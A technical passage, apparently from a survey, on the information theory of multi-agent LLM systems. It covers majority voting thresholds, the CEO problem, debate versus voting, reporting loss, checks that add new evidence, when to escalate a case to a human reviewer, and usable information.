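This is the same process as voting in layers with independent errors, except that the noise comes after the vote instead of before it. When ε is below 1/6, repeated voting holds the error at a stable level. For instance, if components fail 8% of the time, the long-run error is roughly 10%.

Von Neumann's calculation assumes that all three inputs should be the same. A working machine also has to combine inputs that should differ, and then the errors can add up instead of cancelling. Von Neumann therefore put error-correcting majority components between the computing ones. This construction works only if the failure rate is below 0.73%, and the number of components roughly triples with each additional step of the computation. Von Neumann called the procedure impractical.

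The same distinction applies to teams of agents. When three agents read the same contract and answer the same question, two can outvote a mistake by the third. If each reads a different document and the answer depends on all three, voting can't correct a mistake, and a single one may make the team's answer wrong. The voting threshold is of little use for that kind of team.

Later work settled how much better than majority voting one could do. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, recounts that Evans and Schulman found the exact limit for tree-shaped circuits whose gates have an odd number of inputs k. It is

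1/2 − 2^(k − 2) / (k · C(k − 1, (k − 1)/2)),

the same flip rate at which Liu and colleagues' α equals 1 when errors are independent. At or above this rate, no choice of gates allows such circuits to compute every function reliably, so a cleverer rule than majority would not raise the limit. Unger proved that with two inputs per gate, where a majority can be tied, the limit is about 8.9%.

For circuits in which a gate may send its output to several others, Evans and Schulman (1999) give an upper limit on each gate's error rate of 1/2 − 1/(2√k) for k inputs, or 21.1% for three. The same figure appears in the problem of *broadcasting on trees*, where a yes or no starts at the root and every node passes a copy to each of its b children over a link that flips it with probability e. Someone who sees only the copies at the bottom of a very deep tree can still infer the original answer exactly when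 b(1 − 2e)² > 1, a condition that goes back to Kesten and Stigum in 1966. With three children per node, the flip rate has to be below 21.1%.

At error rates between 16.7% and 21.1%, the copies at the bottom still contain a usable signal, but repeated votes among groups of three would erase it. Liu and colleagues stress that their threshold is specific to a procedure with one-bit messages and a majority vote at each node. Messages that also conveyed the size of each majority could change the threshold.

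### What a fixed budget buys

More agents are only worth having if they beat one agent that spends the same budget. Liu and colleagues assume that the bias of a single agent grows as x^β when it spends x tokens on a problem, as long as the bias is small. In a tree whose votes are still near chance, each layer multiplies the bias by α and the number of leaves by b. The bias of the tree therefore grows as N^s, with

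s = log α / log b.

Spreading the budget over a tree can pay off in this range if s > β.

Suppose each node reads nine votes, errors are independent and the flip rate is 10%. Then α is about 1.97 and s is 0.31. If messages use none of the budget, multiplying it by 81 allows two layers, which raise a lead over chance from 2 percentage points to 7.8. With the same larger budget, a single agent would have a lead of only 3.1 points if β is 0.1, but 11.6 points if β is 0.4, in which case the company should not build the tree. The gains from a tree and from a larger single agent both level off eventually, so these comparisons apply only to weak signals.

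Writing and reading messages also uses tokens, about 2mb/(b − 1) per leaf in a large tree. That is 4,500 if reports are 2,000 tokens long and each node reads nine. The best amount of work per leaf is β/(s − β) times that number. With β = 0.1 and s = 0.31, it is about 2,200 tokens, so messages use more than two thirds of the budget. The closer β comes to s, the more tokens a designer should give each leaf and the fewer leaves the budget covers. Liu and colleagues also show that, for a fixed b, the best message length never falls as the budget grows within this range.

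However good the messages are, s cannot exceed 1/2, because the slope g_b is never larger than √b. So if a single agent's lead over chance grows at least as fast as the square root of its budget, the lead of a tree of one-bit majority votes cannot grow faster.

A single agent might come close to this rate quite easily. Liu and colleagues let it spend its budget on repeated attempts and then take a vote. If the attempts were independent, its lead would grow with the square root of their number. A short program can count the votes without error and has no context window to limit it. So the constraints that make a tree necessary hardly apply to plain yes-or-no answers. They matter more when each report is an argument that somebody has to read, but then the one-bit model leaves out much of the report's content.

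### The CEO problem

Berger, Zhang and Viswanathan (1996) introduced the *CEO problem*, which also starts from a decider's limited attention. A chief executive wants to know something that no one in the company can observe directly, such as a competitor's sequence of tactical decisions. Many agents each have a noisy view of it. Together they may send the executive at most R bits per unit of time, however many agents there are.

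If the agents can confer before reporting, a large enough group can usually average away all the noise and then needs only enough bits to describe the truth. Berger and colleagues prove that if the agents cannot confer, no finite R makes the error vanish, even with infinitely many agents. An isolated agent cannot tell which part of its observation is noise, so some of its bits inevitably describe noise.

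Suppose a yes-or-no question has two equally likely answers, and each agent is independently right 90% of the time. A large group that confers can determine the answer and send it to the executive in a single bit. If the agents are isolated and each sends its own answer, a majority vote of seven is still wrong 0.27% of the time. This error falls as the executive accepts more bits but never reaches zero.

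*The Price of Distributed* (Atalik, Köse and Gastpar, 2022) gives exact formulas for how much more agents must communicate when they can't confer with each other, for quantities that follow a bell curve. The table applies these formulas to damage awards with a standard deviation of $60,000, observed by an unlimited number of agents with independent errors of $30,000.

| Total bits per award | Typical error if agents confer | Typical error if they do not |
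|---|---|---|
| 2 | $15,000 | $25,900 |
| 5 | $1,900 | $14,400 |
| 10 | $59 | $9,300 |
| 20 | 6 cents | $6,200 |

Adding agents makes up for some of the noise. To reach a typical error of $15,000, four isolated agents need 10 bits in total, ten need 5.4 and an unlimited number need 4.7. If the agents could confer, they would need 4, 2.3 and 2 bits, so isolated agents need more than twice as many in each case.

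The penalty depends on what the agents are trying to convey. Vempaty and Varshney (2014), in *The Non-Regular CEO Problem*, compare how fast the error of isolated agents falls as R grows. The error falls exponentially when there is a finite set of possible answers, but the mean squared error falls only as 1/R for a quantity that follows a bell curve. They add an intermediate case, where the quantity is confined to a fixed range, such as a project's probability of success, and the error falls as 1/R² under certain conditions on the noise. Isolated agents can therefore share decisions most easily, then probabilities, then unbounded measurements.

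All these results assume that the agents can encode many cases together and agree on a code beforehand. The exact trade-off is still unknown outside special cases such as data that follow a bell curve, and *Shannon Bounds for Quadratic Rate-Distortion Problems* (2024) describes the general problem as formidable. *A Context-Aware CEO Problem* (2023) corrected an inconsistency in the original expression for how fast the error falls. The correction does not affect the contrast between agents who confer and agents who do not.

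Twenty bits fit into two tokens, so a limit on bits hardly constrains a team of language models that has to report one dollar figure. The limit starts to matter if the decider needs hundreds of such figures.

### When talking makes errors more alike

In the CEO problem, conferring helps because the agents pool their raw observations and combine them perfectly. Language models mostly read one another's conclusions instead, so they may adopt the same mistake.

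Suppose three agents reach the correct answer independently 82% of the time. Their majority is right 91.4% of the time. After a discussion, each agent is right 86% of the time, but their errors now have a correlation of 0.6. In Liu and colleagues' model of shared error, the majority is then right only 89.5% of the time, so the team has become less accurate even though each agent has improved.

*The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) reports an experiment on this loss of variety. Its agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash and worked on 11 optimisation problems, with a program scoring each proposed solution. Each model did best on at least one problem, so a mixed team could benefit from its variety. But once agents exchanged complete solutions, the average distance between their proposals fell from 0.315 to 0.229, with most of the drop at the first exchange.

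The next table shows how much interaction changed the score, compared with the same kind of team working independently. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the figures are averages over eight problems.

| Form of interaction | Team with one model | Team with different models |
|---|---|---|
| Agents revise a solution in turn | +0.051 | −0.024 |
| One solves, one reviews, one refines | +0.044 | −0.035 |
| Debate | +0.012 | −0.078 |
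| One plans, others execute | −0.163 | −0.145 |
| Independent proposals, then a synthesis | +0.012 | +0.016 |

Revision, review and debate helped teams whose members thought alike and hurt mixed teams. The design with independent proposals avoided this loss, but its synthesising agent usually copied the best proposal rather than blending ideas. It did so at least 80% of the time on five of seven problems.

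The differences are modest, and most conditions had only five runs. In a separate comparison on three problems, mixed teams had an advantage of 0.188, but without one of those problems it drops to 0.014, which is indistinguishable from zero. The setting also favours variety, because a program can pick out the best proposal and one good attempt is enough, whereas a team that has to vote needs most of its members to be right.

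Criticism worked when the fault was easy to find. When agents had to choose items without exceeding a weight limit, mixed teams that debated produced a valid solution in all ten runs, compared with two out of ten for single-model teams. When they had to find a set of numbers with no three evenly spaced, mixed teams failed in all ten runs while single-model teams succeeded in six. A violation in this problem can be hard to spot because there are so many triples to check. On problems where nearly any answer earns some score, the first round of criticism lowered the score in 17 of 30 runs. The paper's conference abstract highlights this 57% figure, but a split like that would often occur by chance.

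*When Does Communication Help?* (Wu, 2026) uses simple mathematical agents to show that whether communication helps also depends on what the messages carry. Each of 12 agents receives two readings. The first is a noisy clue to a yes-or-no answer. The second is unrelated to the answer and contains an error that all the agents partly share. Each agent decides from its first reading and, without communication, is right 72.6% of the time. The agents then exchange messages for four rounds.

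If the messages keep the two readings separate, the agents in effect average their clues, and accuracy rises to 91.2%. Accuracy falls to 65.9% if the messages mix the readings, because the shared error then enters the number used to make the decision, and averaging cannot remove it. Both cases use the same evidence, network and number of rounds.

Engineers often summarise such a system by its *spectrum*, a list of numbers describing how strongly a round of messages amplifies or damps different patterns in the agents' states. Wu proves that the two systems have identical spectra. Since their gains are 25.3 percentage points apart, any prediction based on the spectrum alone must be wrong by at least 12.6 points for one of them. The spectrum measures how strongly messages affect the agents, but not whether they make the decision more accurate.

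Wu gets much better predictions by also tracking how the first round of messages shifts the decision. In small trained neural networks on two artificial tasks, this method predicted the gain to within about 0.45 percentage points. But it needs cases with known answers and access to the networks' internal workings, and running the full system on the same cases predicted the gain about as well.

In another of Wu's experiments, the agents belonged to four communities, some of which received biased evidence. Communication between communities sometimes raised the average accuracy of individual agents but made the communities with unbiased evidence less accurate, or lowered the accuracy of a vote among all the agents. Using test cases to choose an amount of communication that limited the harm to any community reduced this damage and kept much of the average gain, but it did not rule out harm on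 new cases.

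## Private evidence, new evidence and checks: when an added stage pays

Averaging and voting help when every report is a noisy version of the same answer, but when agents hold different pieces of evidence, even accurate reports can be useless to the team. The two contract clauses that may or may not share a definition of "breach" are an example. In the simplest case, two agents each hold the result of a fair coin toss and must decide whether the results differ. Each agent's posterior that they differ is 50%, whichever result it holds, so even repeatedly exchanging posteriors changes nothing. If one agent instead sends its result, which takes a single bit, the other can work out the answer.

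Mathematicians call this a *parity* problem. Each result alone has no mutual information with the answer, while the two together have one bit.

### Agreement without accuracy

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people start with the same prior and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. *Common knowledge* means that both know the posteriors, both know that both know them, and so on without end. The proof starts with the set of situations that remain possible given the two people's common knowledge. The first person's private information divides this set into pieces, and their posterior must be the same in every piece, or it would not be common knowledge. The probability of the event over the whole set is an average of the posteriors in the pieces, so it equals the first person's posterior. By the same argument, it also equals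 the second person's, so the two posteriors are equal.

Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin of unknown bias, with all biases equally likely beforehand. Two people each toss it once in private, and one gets heads and the other tails. Their posteriors for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. Once they exchange these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both settle on 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, this inference fails, because three heads in four tosses also give 2/3. Further exchanges must still end in equal posteriors, but the theorem does not guarantee that these match the posterior based on all the tosses together. In the parity problem, the agents' posteriors are equal from the start, so they learn nothing by exchanging them.

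Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that two agents with a common prior and finitely many possible observations always reach a common posterior if they keep exchanging their current posteriors. The agents may repeat the same conflicting posteriors for any number of rounds before they suddenly agree, and the posterior they agree on can differ from the one that pooled evidence would give. However, they also proved that for almost every choice of the underlying probabilities, one exchange is as good as pooling the evidence.

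Suppose instead that the first coin lands heads 51% of the time and the second 52%. The first agent now reports a 52% chance that the coins differ if its coin landed tails, and a 48% chance if it landed heads, so the second agent can infer the result from the report. This works only if the agents know the exact probabilities and pass on exact figures. Two language models that round to the nearest ten per cent would both report 50% whatever their coins showed, and neither could infer the other's result.

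*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) measures how bad an agreed decision can be. In the two-agent version of its example, each agent holds a random digit from 0 to 9, and the team has to name the last digit of the sum. A correct 0 earns 1, and any other correct answer earns slightly less. All ten answers are equally likely given either digit alone, so both agents prefer 0 for its slightly higher reward. They agree on 0 at once, nothing they report about their preferred answers can change this, and they are right 10% of the time. They would always be right if they shared their digits. With three agents and the last digits of two such sums to name, the agreed answer is right 1% of the time.

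They also prove a lower limit on the reward. The limit depends on N, the smallest number of groups into which the possible pairs of observations can be sorted so that knowing the group is enough to earn a target reward. Each group must combine a set of observations for one agent with a set for the other. If rewards are never negative and two agents have reached an agreement that no further exchange could change, their expected reward is at least the target divided by √N. In the digit game, at most 100 groups are needed, so the agents are guaranteed about a tenth of the full reward, and they earn about that much.

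Such lasting agreement can take a long time to reach. In another example, two agents hold numbers from 1 to 100 that are either equal or adjacent, and they must decide which. Each equal pair is 1.5 times as likely as each adjacent pair. An agent whose number has two neighbours gives equality a probability of 1.5/3.5, or 43%, and votes "different". An agent with 1 or 100 has only one neighbour and votes "equal". Usually both vote "different" in the first round, which looks like a consensus, but they have learned only that neither number is 1 or 100. Each further round rules out only the next number at each end, and Bedaywi and colleagues prove that the expected number of rounds grows in proportion to the range. Yet the agents could settle the question with two bits if each revealed only whether its number was odd or even, because the numbers are equal exactly when those answers match.

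Agreement leads to good decisions under extra conditions. One of these, which Bedaywi and colleagues cite from earlier work, builds on signals that are independent once the answer is known. The private coin tosses in Aumann's example are independent given the coin's bias, but in the parity problem, anyone who knows the answer and one result can work out the other. Bedaywi and colleagues also give an algorithm that quickly finds a good protocol whenever a short one exists. The protocol's messages can be exponentially longer than the shortest ones, but their length does not depend on how many observations are possible. The algorithm needs a complete list of the probabilities and rewards, which a designer of language-model teams rarely has.

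### What probability reports leave out

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* defines *reporting loss* as the increase in Bayes risk under log loss when the decider has the agents' exact posteriors instead of the evidence behind them. It is the posterior distortion of the message that lists the correct local posteriors, so it excludes any error in estimating them. In the parity problem, the reporting loss is the full bit, or 0.693 nats.

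The loss is zero when private observations are independent given the answer and the shared evidence. To combine the reports of n agents correctly, the decider then uses the rule

log-odds of the answer = sum of the agents' log-odds − (n − 1) × log-odds from the shared evidence alone.

The subtraction is needed because every agent has already counted the shared evidence. Suppose a machine is as likely to be faulty as not, and an inspection that is right 75% of the time indicates a fault. Three agents know this, and each also has a private sensor that is right 70% of the time and shows no fault. Each agent therefore puts the odds of a fault at 3 × 3/7, a probability of 56%. Averaging the three reports gives 56%, and adding their log-odds gives 68%. The corrected rule counts the inspection only once and gives 19%, because the three sensor readings together outweigh it. All three agents can therefore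 be correct, given what each knows, to consider a fault more likely than not, even though their combined evidence makes one unlikely.

The experiments used synthetic tasks with known probabilities and ran mainly on the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of the open-weight model Qwen3.5. In one task, the first agent knew the connector, capacity and temperature rating a customer had ordered, and the second knew the same specifications for the product delivered. Combining their probabilities by the corrected rule gave the right verdict on compatibility in 44 of 60 cases. When a fixed program forwarded the specifications instead, a model that read them was right in all 60. Both Qwen models had reported the exact local probabilities, so the 16 errors came from the message format.

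A further task varied the reporting loss in steps. Each agent had one bit of a two-bit code and a sensor that was right 70% of the time. Whether the two bits matched was another clue, which no agent could use alone. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the table compares the theoretical loss with the measured gap between pooling the reports and reading all the evidence.

| How often the code clue is wrong | Reporting loss (nats) | Measured gap (nats) |
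|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 30% | 0.060 | 0.057 |
| 10% | 0.275 | 0.290 |
| 2% | 0.457 | 0.457 |
| Never | 0.541 | 0.541 |

Three more settings kept the Bayes risk with full evidence at 0.300 nats and moved information from the sensors to the code. The reporting loss rose from 0.074 to 0.393 nats, and the measured gap rose with it. The loss therefore depends on how the evidence is divided, even when the question as a whole is equally hard. The smaller model fitted the theory less well because it misestimated some local probabilities and because 19 of its 288 predictions from the full evidence were invalid.

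If probabilities are not enough, agents have to send facts, and someone has to choose which ones. In a lookup task, one agent held a table of 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries and another knew which entry mattered. If the first agent must send its message without knowing the query, it needs a number of bits proportional to the table's size for a reliable answer. If the second agent asks first, 6 bits for the query and 1 for the reply are enough for 64 entries. With a limit of 64 tokens for all messages, asking first gave the right answer in all 100 cases for both Qwen models, compared with 74 when a program sent as many entries as would fit.

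That advantage depended on a wasteful format, in which every entry carried its own label. When a program packed the table into a compact code, the whole table fitted into 64 tokens, and the 27-billion-parameter model answered all 50 sampled cases correctly without asking. Asking also took three model calls instead of one, and raised that model's total use from 4,700 tokens per case to about 12,200. The benefit also depends on the agent sending a query. Gemma-4-E4B, a model from another family, left out the query in 32 of 50 exchanges and did slightly worse with the asking step (35 correct answers) than without it (37).

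### Sending probabilities or actions

Probability reports can still be much better than bare recommendations. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, compare the two in a chain of parities. In a three-step version, b₁, b₂ and b₃ are each +1 or −1 at random. The first agent knows b₁ and b₃, the second knows b₂, and the chance that the answer is yes is

0.5 + 0.20·b₁ + 0.15·b₁b₂ + 0.10·b₁b₂b₃.

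The agents take turns to speak. The table shows what they send when b₁ and b₃ are +1 and b₂ is −1.

| Round | Speaker | If they send probabilities | If they send actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First agent | 70% | Yes |
| 2 | Second agent | 55% | Yes |
| 3 | First agent | 45% | Yes |

The second agent infers from the 70% that b₁ is +1 and lowers the figure because of b₂. The first agent can then infer b₂ and add b₃. With action messages, the second agent answers yes whatever b₂ is, because its evidence is too weak to reverse the recommendation, so the first agent learns nothing. Shi and colleagues prove that if the first weight is larger than the second, action messages only repeat b₁, however many rounds there are.

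In this example the final action differs from the best one in a quarter of all cases. Accuracy falls only slightly, from 72.5% to 70%, because in those cases the full evidence favors the best action by odds of just 55 to 45. As with the bare verdict, the loss would matter more if the decider had unequal stakes or could ask a lawyer.

The theorem for probability messages requires every sequence of bits revealed so far to produce a different number, so that the number identifies the sequence. The coin-toss problem breaks this condition because its first term is missing, which makes the first report 50% either way. Real agents can also distort their reports by being overconfident or by drifting towards the previous speaker's figure. Shi and colleagues prove that this distortion can be corrected if it is regular. A program that has seen enough past conversations with known answers can learn what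 each pair of successive reports implies and send the corrected figure instead, which in their proof recovers the exact posterior.

They then tested language models on mazes of 6 by 6 cells. Two agents each saw a map with half the cells hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents exchanged messages about the next move for four rounds. Small networks trained on the task improved from round to round with probability messages but not with action messages. When four GPT models wrote down their probabilities, three did about as well as with action messages or worse, and GPT-4.1-mini did slightly better. Correcting the written probabilities with a program trained on 100 other mazes at least doubled every model's average success rate after four rounds.

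Part of that gain had little to do with communication. The path ran from the top left corner to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with an even split between down and right worked about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the trained correction was slightly better. The correcting program also had information from solved mazes that the agents sending actions lacked, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the message format.

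### When a check adds evidence

So far the missing evidence was somewhere in the team. A check can bring in evidence that no agent had, such as the result of running a program. Let M be what the last agent already has and W the result of the check. Corollary 9 of Ao and colleagues is that

V(M, W; ℓ) ≤ V(M; ℓ)

for every bounded loss ℓ, and that the inequality is strict for at least one loss if W is not redundant. W is redundant if M together with W is no more informative about the answer than M alone, in Blackwell's sense.

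The inequality holds because the decider can ignore W. By Blackwell's theorem, the two sides are equal for every loss if W is redundant, and otherwise W helps with at least one decision. A critic that only rereads the transcript produces a garbling of the transcript, so it cannot lower the Bayes risk. Such a critic can still bring a real decider that misread something closer to that limit. A critic that goes back to the contract can lower the Bayes risk, because the contract contains information that the message lost. In the running example, rereading the original verdict would raise the decider's accuracy from 82% back to 90%.

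The corollary guarantees a gain for some decision, which may not be the one the team faces. Suppose an agent whose verdict is 90% reliable could decide immediately, but the company adds a stage that has its own check. The verdict crosses a hop that flips it 10% of the time, so it arrives 82% reliable. The check is independent of the verdict given the true answer. The last column uses the same stakes as before, a loss of 20 for a wrongful notice and 1 for a missed exit.

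| Arrangement | Accuracy of a plain guess | Log loss (bits) | Average loss at 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent decides | 90% | 0.469 | 0.50 |
| Extra stage, no new signal | 82% | 0.680 | 0.50 |
| Extra stage, new signal right 70% of the time | 82% | 0.609 | 0.50 |
| Extra stage, new signal right 90% of the time | 90% | 0.347 | 0.31 |
| Extra stage, new signal right 95% of the time | 95% | 0.221 | 0.20 |

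With two yes-or-no signals, the best plain guess follows the more reliable one, so the 70% signal never changes the guess and the team is still 8 points less accurate than without the extra stage. The extra stage breaks even on accuracy if its signal is right 90% of the time. Under log loss it breaks even at just over 83%, because a probability report can use both signals at once. At stakes of 20 to 1, the threshold for sending notice is 20/21, or about 95.2%, so a 95% signal is not enough by itself. If the relayed verdict agrees with it, the posterior rises to 98.9% and the company can act, even though the relayed verdict, as the weaker signal, would not change a plain guess.

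One weak signal cannot outweigh the relayed verdict, but two independent signals that are each right 70% of the time can together, raising accuracy to 83.4%. Getting past 90% takes seven such signals. If a program copied the verdict to the new stage without errors, adding the stage could never make an ideal decider less accurate, because the harm in the table comes entirely from the hop.

### Debate without new evidence

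In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, often for several rounds before a final vote. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) model each agent's belief as a set of weights on the possible answers. Each agent picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight, then adds one unit of weight to an answer for each agent that gave it.

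Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, a belief of 60%. On average, three of the five answers in the first round are right, so the new belief is (6 + 3)/(10 + 5), which is again 60%. A round with five right answers raises it to 73%, and a round with five wrong ones lowers it to 40%. Choi and colleagues prove that, under this model, belief in the right answer is a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. The theorem assumes that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads. This holds for identical agents that all read one another.

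Corollary 9 limits what an ideal reasoner could achieve, whereas the martingale result describes how certain imperfect agents move on average below that limit. These agents count each answer as another observation, even if they have all read the same text and the answer adds nothing new, and they ignore the arguments that come with it. Such arguments could shift real agents towards the truth, or away from it if they are persuasive but wrong.

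The experiments compared debate among five agents with a simple vote among five agents, on seven sets of questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent was right 72.1% of the time on average, a vote 76.9%, and the best form of debate 73.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. On questions in professional medicine, however, every form of debate among Qwen agents did slightly better than a vote. The best form was right 81.6% of the time, and the vote 79.4%. When the agents had roles such as doctor and psychologist, the best form of debate again led by about 2 points, but debate steered by a central agent did worse than the vote.

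Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. But the model does not readily explain the results on arithmetic questions, where a vote was right 99% of the time before any debate and only 67% after five rounds, compared with 81% for a single agent.

They also tried a variant in which an agent that had once given the right answer kept it. This raised accuracy on formal logic after five rounds from 50% to 68%, but running it requires knowing the right answer, which is the strongest kind of exogenous signal. Two more realistic variants pulled agents towards the previous round's majority. Both did better on average than ordinary debate in nearly every setting, but neither beat the plain vote.

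Later papers propose ways to give the martingale an upward drift. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), agents send their confidence with their answers, and expected belief in the right answer rises if confidence tends to be higher when the answer is right. In the example above, if right answers counted for 1.5 units and wrong ones for 1, a typical round would raise the belief from 60% to about 64%. In that model, making the agents more diverse improves the chance of starting with a right answer but doesn't change how they update. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gets a similar drift by training agents to criticise what they read, provided that their criticism favours the truth.

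This is all consistent with Corollary 9, because the agents already had the confidence information and their bare answers omitted it. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents the martingale result alongside a 2025 proof by Hu and others that debate can beat a majority vote. That proof uses a different model, in which agents treat one another's answers as clues to an underlying concept, and it assumes that at least one agent starts with a correct answer.

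### Another model as a source of evidence

Knowledge that only one agent has counts as a private signal, so a model trained on different data can qualify as a check even if it reads the same file. *TRACE* (2026) values an added agent by how much it reduces correlation within the team, and treats a debate among copies of one model as close to a single agent. This is a modelling assumption, not a theorem. Corollary 9 suggests testing whether the second model's answer still varies with the truth among cases in which the decider received the same message. If it does, the answer is not redundant.

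Suppose the relayed verdict is right 82% of the time, and so is a second model. If their errors are independent, they agree in 70% of cases, and the shared answer is right in 95% of those. When they disagree, each answer is equally likely to be right. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, they agree in 88% of cases, but the shared answer is right in only 86% of those. If they always err together, the second model adds nothing. If the system must always answer, it is right 82% of the time in all three scenarios, so a test that counts only correct answers would show no benefit from the second model, even with independent errors.

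Two models with different names or suppliers can still make the same errors, because they may have learned them from the same texts. Tools call for the same caution, since Ao and colleagues saw a large gain from a lookup tool only where the model did not already know the answers.

### When to ask a person

Knowing which cases are doubtful is useful if the team can do something other than guess. Theorem 10 of Ao and colleagues covers a last agent that can pass a case to a human reviewer. Let R_a be the lowest expected loss from acting on the information at hand, and R_h the expected loss of a review, including the fee, the delay and the reviewer's own errors. The best rule is to act if R_a ≤ R_h and to escalate otherwise, and the lowest achievable loss is the smaller of R_a and R_h, averaged over the possible states of information. The rule is optimal because it picks the option with the smaller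 expected loss in every state.

Suppose a mistake in either direction carries a loss of 1, a review adds a loss of 0.1, and the reviewer errs 5% of the time. The expected loss from escalating a case, R_h, is then 0.15. An agent with only the relayed verdict faces a risk of 0.18 in every case, so it should escalate them all, for an average loss of 0.15. With a second model whose errors are independent, the agent can act when the two agree, at a risk of 0.046, and escalate the rest. This cuts the average loss by about half, to 0.077, even though the second model would not improve the agent's accuracy if it had to decide every case without escalating. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the loss falls only to 0.139.

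Ao and colleagues advise against escalating after a fixed number of rounds, or merely because agents disagree. If a review added 0.6 to the loss in the example, the agent should decide without one even when the two models disagree, since its expected loss is then only 0.5. Low confidence is also the wrong trigger, because equally confident verdicts can carry different expected losses. For example, an agent might hold the original 90% verdict at stakes of 20 to 1, with a review available that adds 0.3 to its loss. If the verdict is no, staying put has an expected loss of 0.1, so the agent should do that without a review. If the verdict is yes, staying put is still its best choice alone, but the expected loss is 0.9, so it should escalate. Escalating only on a yes lowers the average loss from 0.5 to 0.2.

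The rule depends on an accurate estimate of R_a, and an overconfident agent will escalate too rarely. If it believes the relayed verdict is right 99% of the time, it estimates its risk at 0.01 and never asks for a review that costs 0.15, though its actual risk is 0.18. R_h depends on what the reviewer reads. A lawyer who receives only the summariser's paragraph knows no more about the missing amendment than the agent does, so the escalation has to include the contract file.

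## Complete messages that a limited receiver cannot use

A reviewer who receives the whole contract file still has to work out what it implies. The theory so far assumes the reviewer does this perfectly, because the Bayes risk describes a reader that draws every valid conclusion from what it has. Language models often miss some of those conclusions. Shi and colleagues note that an agent may fail to reach the correct answer even after receiving everything another agent has observed. A message with no posterior distortion can therefore still lead to bad decisions, and a message that loses information can lead to better decisions than the original evidence would.

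### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information relative to what a reader can do with it. Let V be the set of prediction rules that the reader is able to apply, each of which turns an input into probabilities for the possible answers. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average log loss that any of these rules can reach with the input X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without an input. The *usable information* is the difference:

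I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues require that the reader can always ignore the input, so usable information is never negative on average. It can be negative in a single case, which means the model does better there by ignoring the input (*Mecha-nudges for Machines*, 2026).

Suppose the last agent must decide whether the two contract clauses share a definition of "breach", but can only weigh each clause separately and add up the results. It gets no usable information from the clauses, because answering the question requires comparing them. If an earlier agent compares them and writes "the definitions match", the last agent gets the full bit. The note is a garbling of the clauses, yet it contains more usable information than they do, so the data-processing inequality fails for usable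 information.

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encryption. A reader with unlimited computing power could work out the plain text from the encrypted text, so both have the same mutual information with any answer, but a person or a language model learns almost nothing from the encrypted version. Xu and colleagues describe decryption as creating usable information, which violates the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) objects that processing only makes existing information more usable. This is a disagreement about terms, since the inequality still holds for mutual information.

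A team that relays shared evidence still cannot beat one ideal decision maker, but it can beat one limited reader. For example, the agent that only weighs the clauses does better when another agent compares them first. Usable information can also increase at a hop, so a later agent can make up for an earlier one's poor presentation.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, extend the idea to what a limited observer can learn from data. They point to AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself. The games' rules and the learning algorithm are short, so classical theory implies that AlphaZero gained almost no information in training. Data order also matters to a limited observer. Language models learn English better from left to right than in reverse, although both directions contain the same total information. The order of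 evidence in a message might matter to an agent for similar reasons.

### Gain minus tax

Xie and colleagues apply this view of the reader to a single handoff from a main agent with broad context to an executor with a limited view of the task. They compare the executor with the best decision rule within the same computational limits. The error rates in the table are invented.

| | Without the message | With the message |
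|---|---|---|
| Actual executor | 30% | 25% |
| Best executor of the same kind | 20% | 5% |

The *gain* is the improvement that the message makes possible for the best executor, here 15 points. The protocol tax is the growth of the gap between the two executors, from 10 points to 20. The value of the message is the actual executor's improvement, so

value = gain − tax = 15 − 10 = 5 points.

Under log loss, Xie and colleagues derive a condition for when a compressed message beats the raw context:

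advantage of compression = tax saved − omitted information − decoder mismatch.

The omitted information is what the raw context would still tell an ideal reader who already had the message and the executor's local view. It equals the message's posterior distortion given that local view. The *decoder mismatch* is how far the best executor falls short of an ideal reader when given the message, minus how far it falls short when given the raw context. It is negative if the message is easier to use than the raw context. If a summary reduces the tax by 0.25 bits, omits 0.10 bits and has a mismatch of 0.05 bits, it beats the full file by 0.25 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.10 bits.

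### A sufficient message with an error rate near one half

Xie and colleagues also prove that a message can keep all the relevant information and be much shorter than the context, yet still leave a limited executor with an error rate arbitrarily close to one half. The construction works as follows for 100 equally likely cases.

1. The context contains a number from 0 to 99 and some irrelevant filler. The right answer is yes if the number is 50 or more.
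2. The executor can only compare a number with a cutoff. Given the context, it uses a cutoff of 50 and makes no errors.
3. The message drops the filler and recodes the number. The numbers 0 to 49 become the even numbers 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 98, and the numbers 50 to 99 become the odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 99.
4. The message still determines the answer, because odd means yes. But yes and no now alternate along the number line, so even the best cutoff is wrong in 49 of the 100 cases.

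With more numbers, the error rate approaches 50%. With more filler, the message becomes as short as one likes relative to the context.

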